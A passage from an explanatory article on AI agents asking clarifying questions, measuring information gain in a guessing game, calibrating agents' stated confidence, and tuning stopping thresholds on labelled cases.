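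Across five agents, the average success rate was 23.6% without clarification and 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that lacked this training, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate was 23.0%. The result is encouraging because the trained model had seen only shop tasks in training but helped more on airline tasks. However, the airline test had only 50 tasks.

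Even complete information has limited value to an agent that can't use it. One of the five agents succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without clarification and 18.0% when it had the user's full intent from the start. Its success rate peaked at a little over 21% when the clarifier could ask a moderate number of questions, then fell when the clarifier could ask more. Deng and colleagues suggest that redundant exchanges distracted the agent. An EIG calculation accounts for neither effect and assumes that more information never hurts.

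### Informative questions and shorter games

In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), a model tries to identify a hidden object by asking up to 50 free-form questions, without a list of candidates. After each reply, another model names concepts that the reply supports and scores them, for example 0.9 for metal and 0.7 for steel. The researchers multiply each concept's weight by e raised to the concept's score, then rescale the weights to sum to one. They measure the information gained as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old weights.

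Across 858 games, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a 43% shorter expected game. A second measure, which used a database of common-sense facts to eliminate objects, was associated with a 19% shorter game.

This correlation doesn't show that a system could shorten games by choosing questions with a high EIG. The researchers calculated the gain after the reply, but a questioner has to predict it before choosing a question. Some objects may also be easy to describe, which would lead to both informative replies and short games regardless of the questioner's skill.

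The measure differs from a fall in entropy over hypotheses, partly because its concepts can overlap, as when an object is both metal and steel. It also gives higher scores to replies that raise new topics. The formula sets a new concept's previous weight to 10⁻¹², so a new concept that ends up with 10% of the weight adds about 3.7 bits on its own. Early replies probably raise new topics more often than late ones, so a game that ends early could have a higher average for that reason alone.

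A controlled comparison in the same study is better evidence about open-ended questions. Llama-3.3-70B identified the object in 32.1% of games when it could ask only yes-or-no questions, and in 39.4% when it could ask anything, though 94% of its questions were still closed. When Hutson and colleagues required open-ended questions, success rose to 97.4%. This shows that richer replies help, but the model did not choose its questions by calculating how much information each would provide, and it never had to decide when to stop because a correct guess ended the game.

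### Good rankings and bad stopping points

Suppose a model assigns 96–99% confidence to every right answer and 91–95% to every wrong one. Its scores rank the answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but a system that stops asking at 90% confidence would accept every wrong answer along with the right ones. Stopping only above 95% would exclude the wrong answers, so the scores can guide stopping even though they aren't accurate probabilities of being right.

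Real scores usually have both problems. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had agents state at every step how likely they were to complete their task, and compared these probabilities with a forecast based on the step number alone. The agents acted freely, but each run was counted only as a success or a failure. In 512 household episodes with Qwen3.5-9B, the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.53, while the step number had 0.76, because failing runs tend to be long. For Llama-3.1-8B, the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.29, so a monitor would have done better by reversing them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering 300 questions, the stated probabilities ranked runs better than the step number did but were too high at every step.

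The error also changed during a run, which was limited to 50 steps. Qwen's probabilities were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over steps 41 to 50. An agent with this pattern asks for help when it is doing well and carries on when it is failing. An average over the whole run hides much of the problem because the early and late errors partly cancel.

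A high AUROC can be misleading. Matsnev multiplied the stated confidence from every step of a household task and corrected for length to get one score. For GPT-5.1, this score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90–0.96. The stated confidence may have contributed almost nothing, since replacing it with random numbers gave an AUROC of 0.92–0.94. Scores built from random numbers did about as well because they also tended to fall as the run got longer.

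### Tuning a threshold on labelled cases

A developer can use labelled cases to correct how they interpret a score. In the example with perfect rankings, a developer who had checked some answers would move the threshold from 90% to between 95% and 96%, and every decision would be right. This works even if the scores are not true probabilities. In the game with 10 points at stake, the developer only needs to find the stated confidence above which answers are right more than 85% of the time.

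A developer can also recalibrate the whole scale by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. Lin and colleagues used a curve that never falls, so it preserves the order of the scores except where it creates ties. On the 300 questions, with an earlier Qwen model, the overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence late in the runs hardly changed because the curve didn't take the step into account. For Llama on the household tasks, the error fell almost to zero because the stated probabilities were so uninformative that the curve turned nearly all of them into the same forecast, 11%. The AUROC was 0.50, so the agent couldn't use these calibrated forecasts to decide which runs to stop. About 32% of the runs succeeded, but the average counts every step separately, so the long failing runs pull it down to 11%.

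A tuned threshold works only for cases like those used to tune it. Dong and colleagues' results show that the best stopping rule changes with the penalty for asking a question, and Matsnev's show that it changes with the task. For DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, raising the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 improved the F1 score on household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88. On shopping tasks, the same change lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.19, and the agent missed 86% of the incomplete requests.

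The threshold can fail when the mix of easy and hard cases changes, even if the model, the task and the cost stay the same. Suppose that when a model's stated confidence is 95%, it is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If 95% of the labelled cases are easy, 88% of these answers are right, which is above the 85% cutoff, so the system learns to act without asking. If hard cases later make up half of the total, only 70% of the answers are right. The system still acts without asking and earns 7 points per case, when asking would earn 8. Because the stated confidence remains 95%, the developer can discover the change only by checking new cases.
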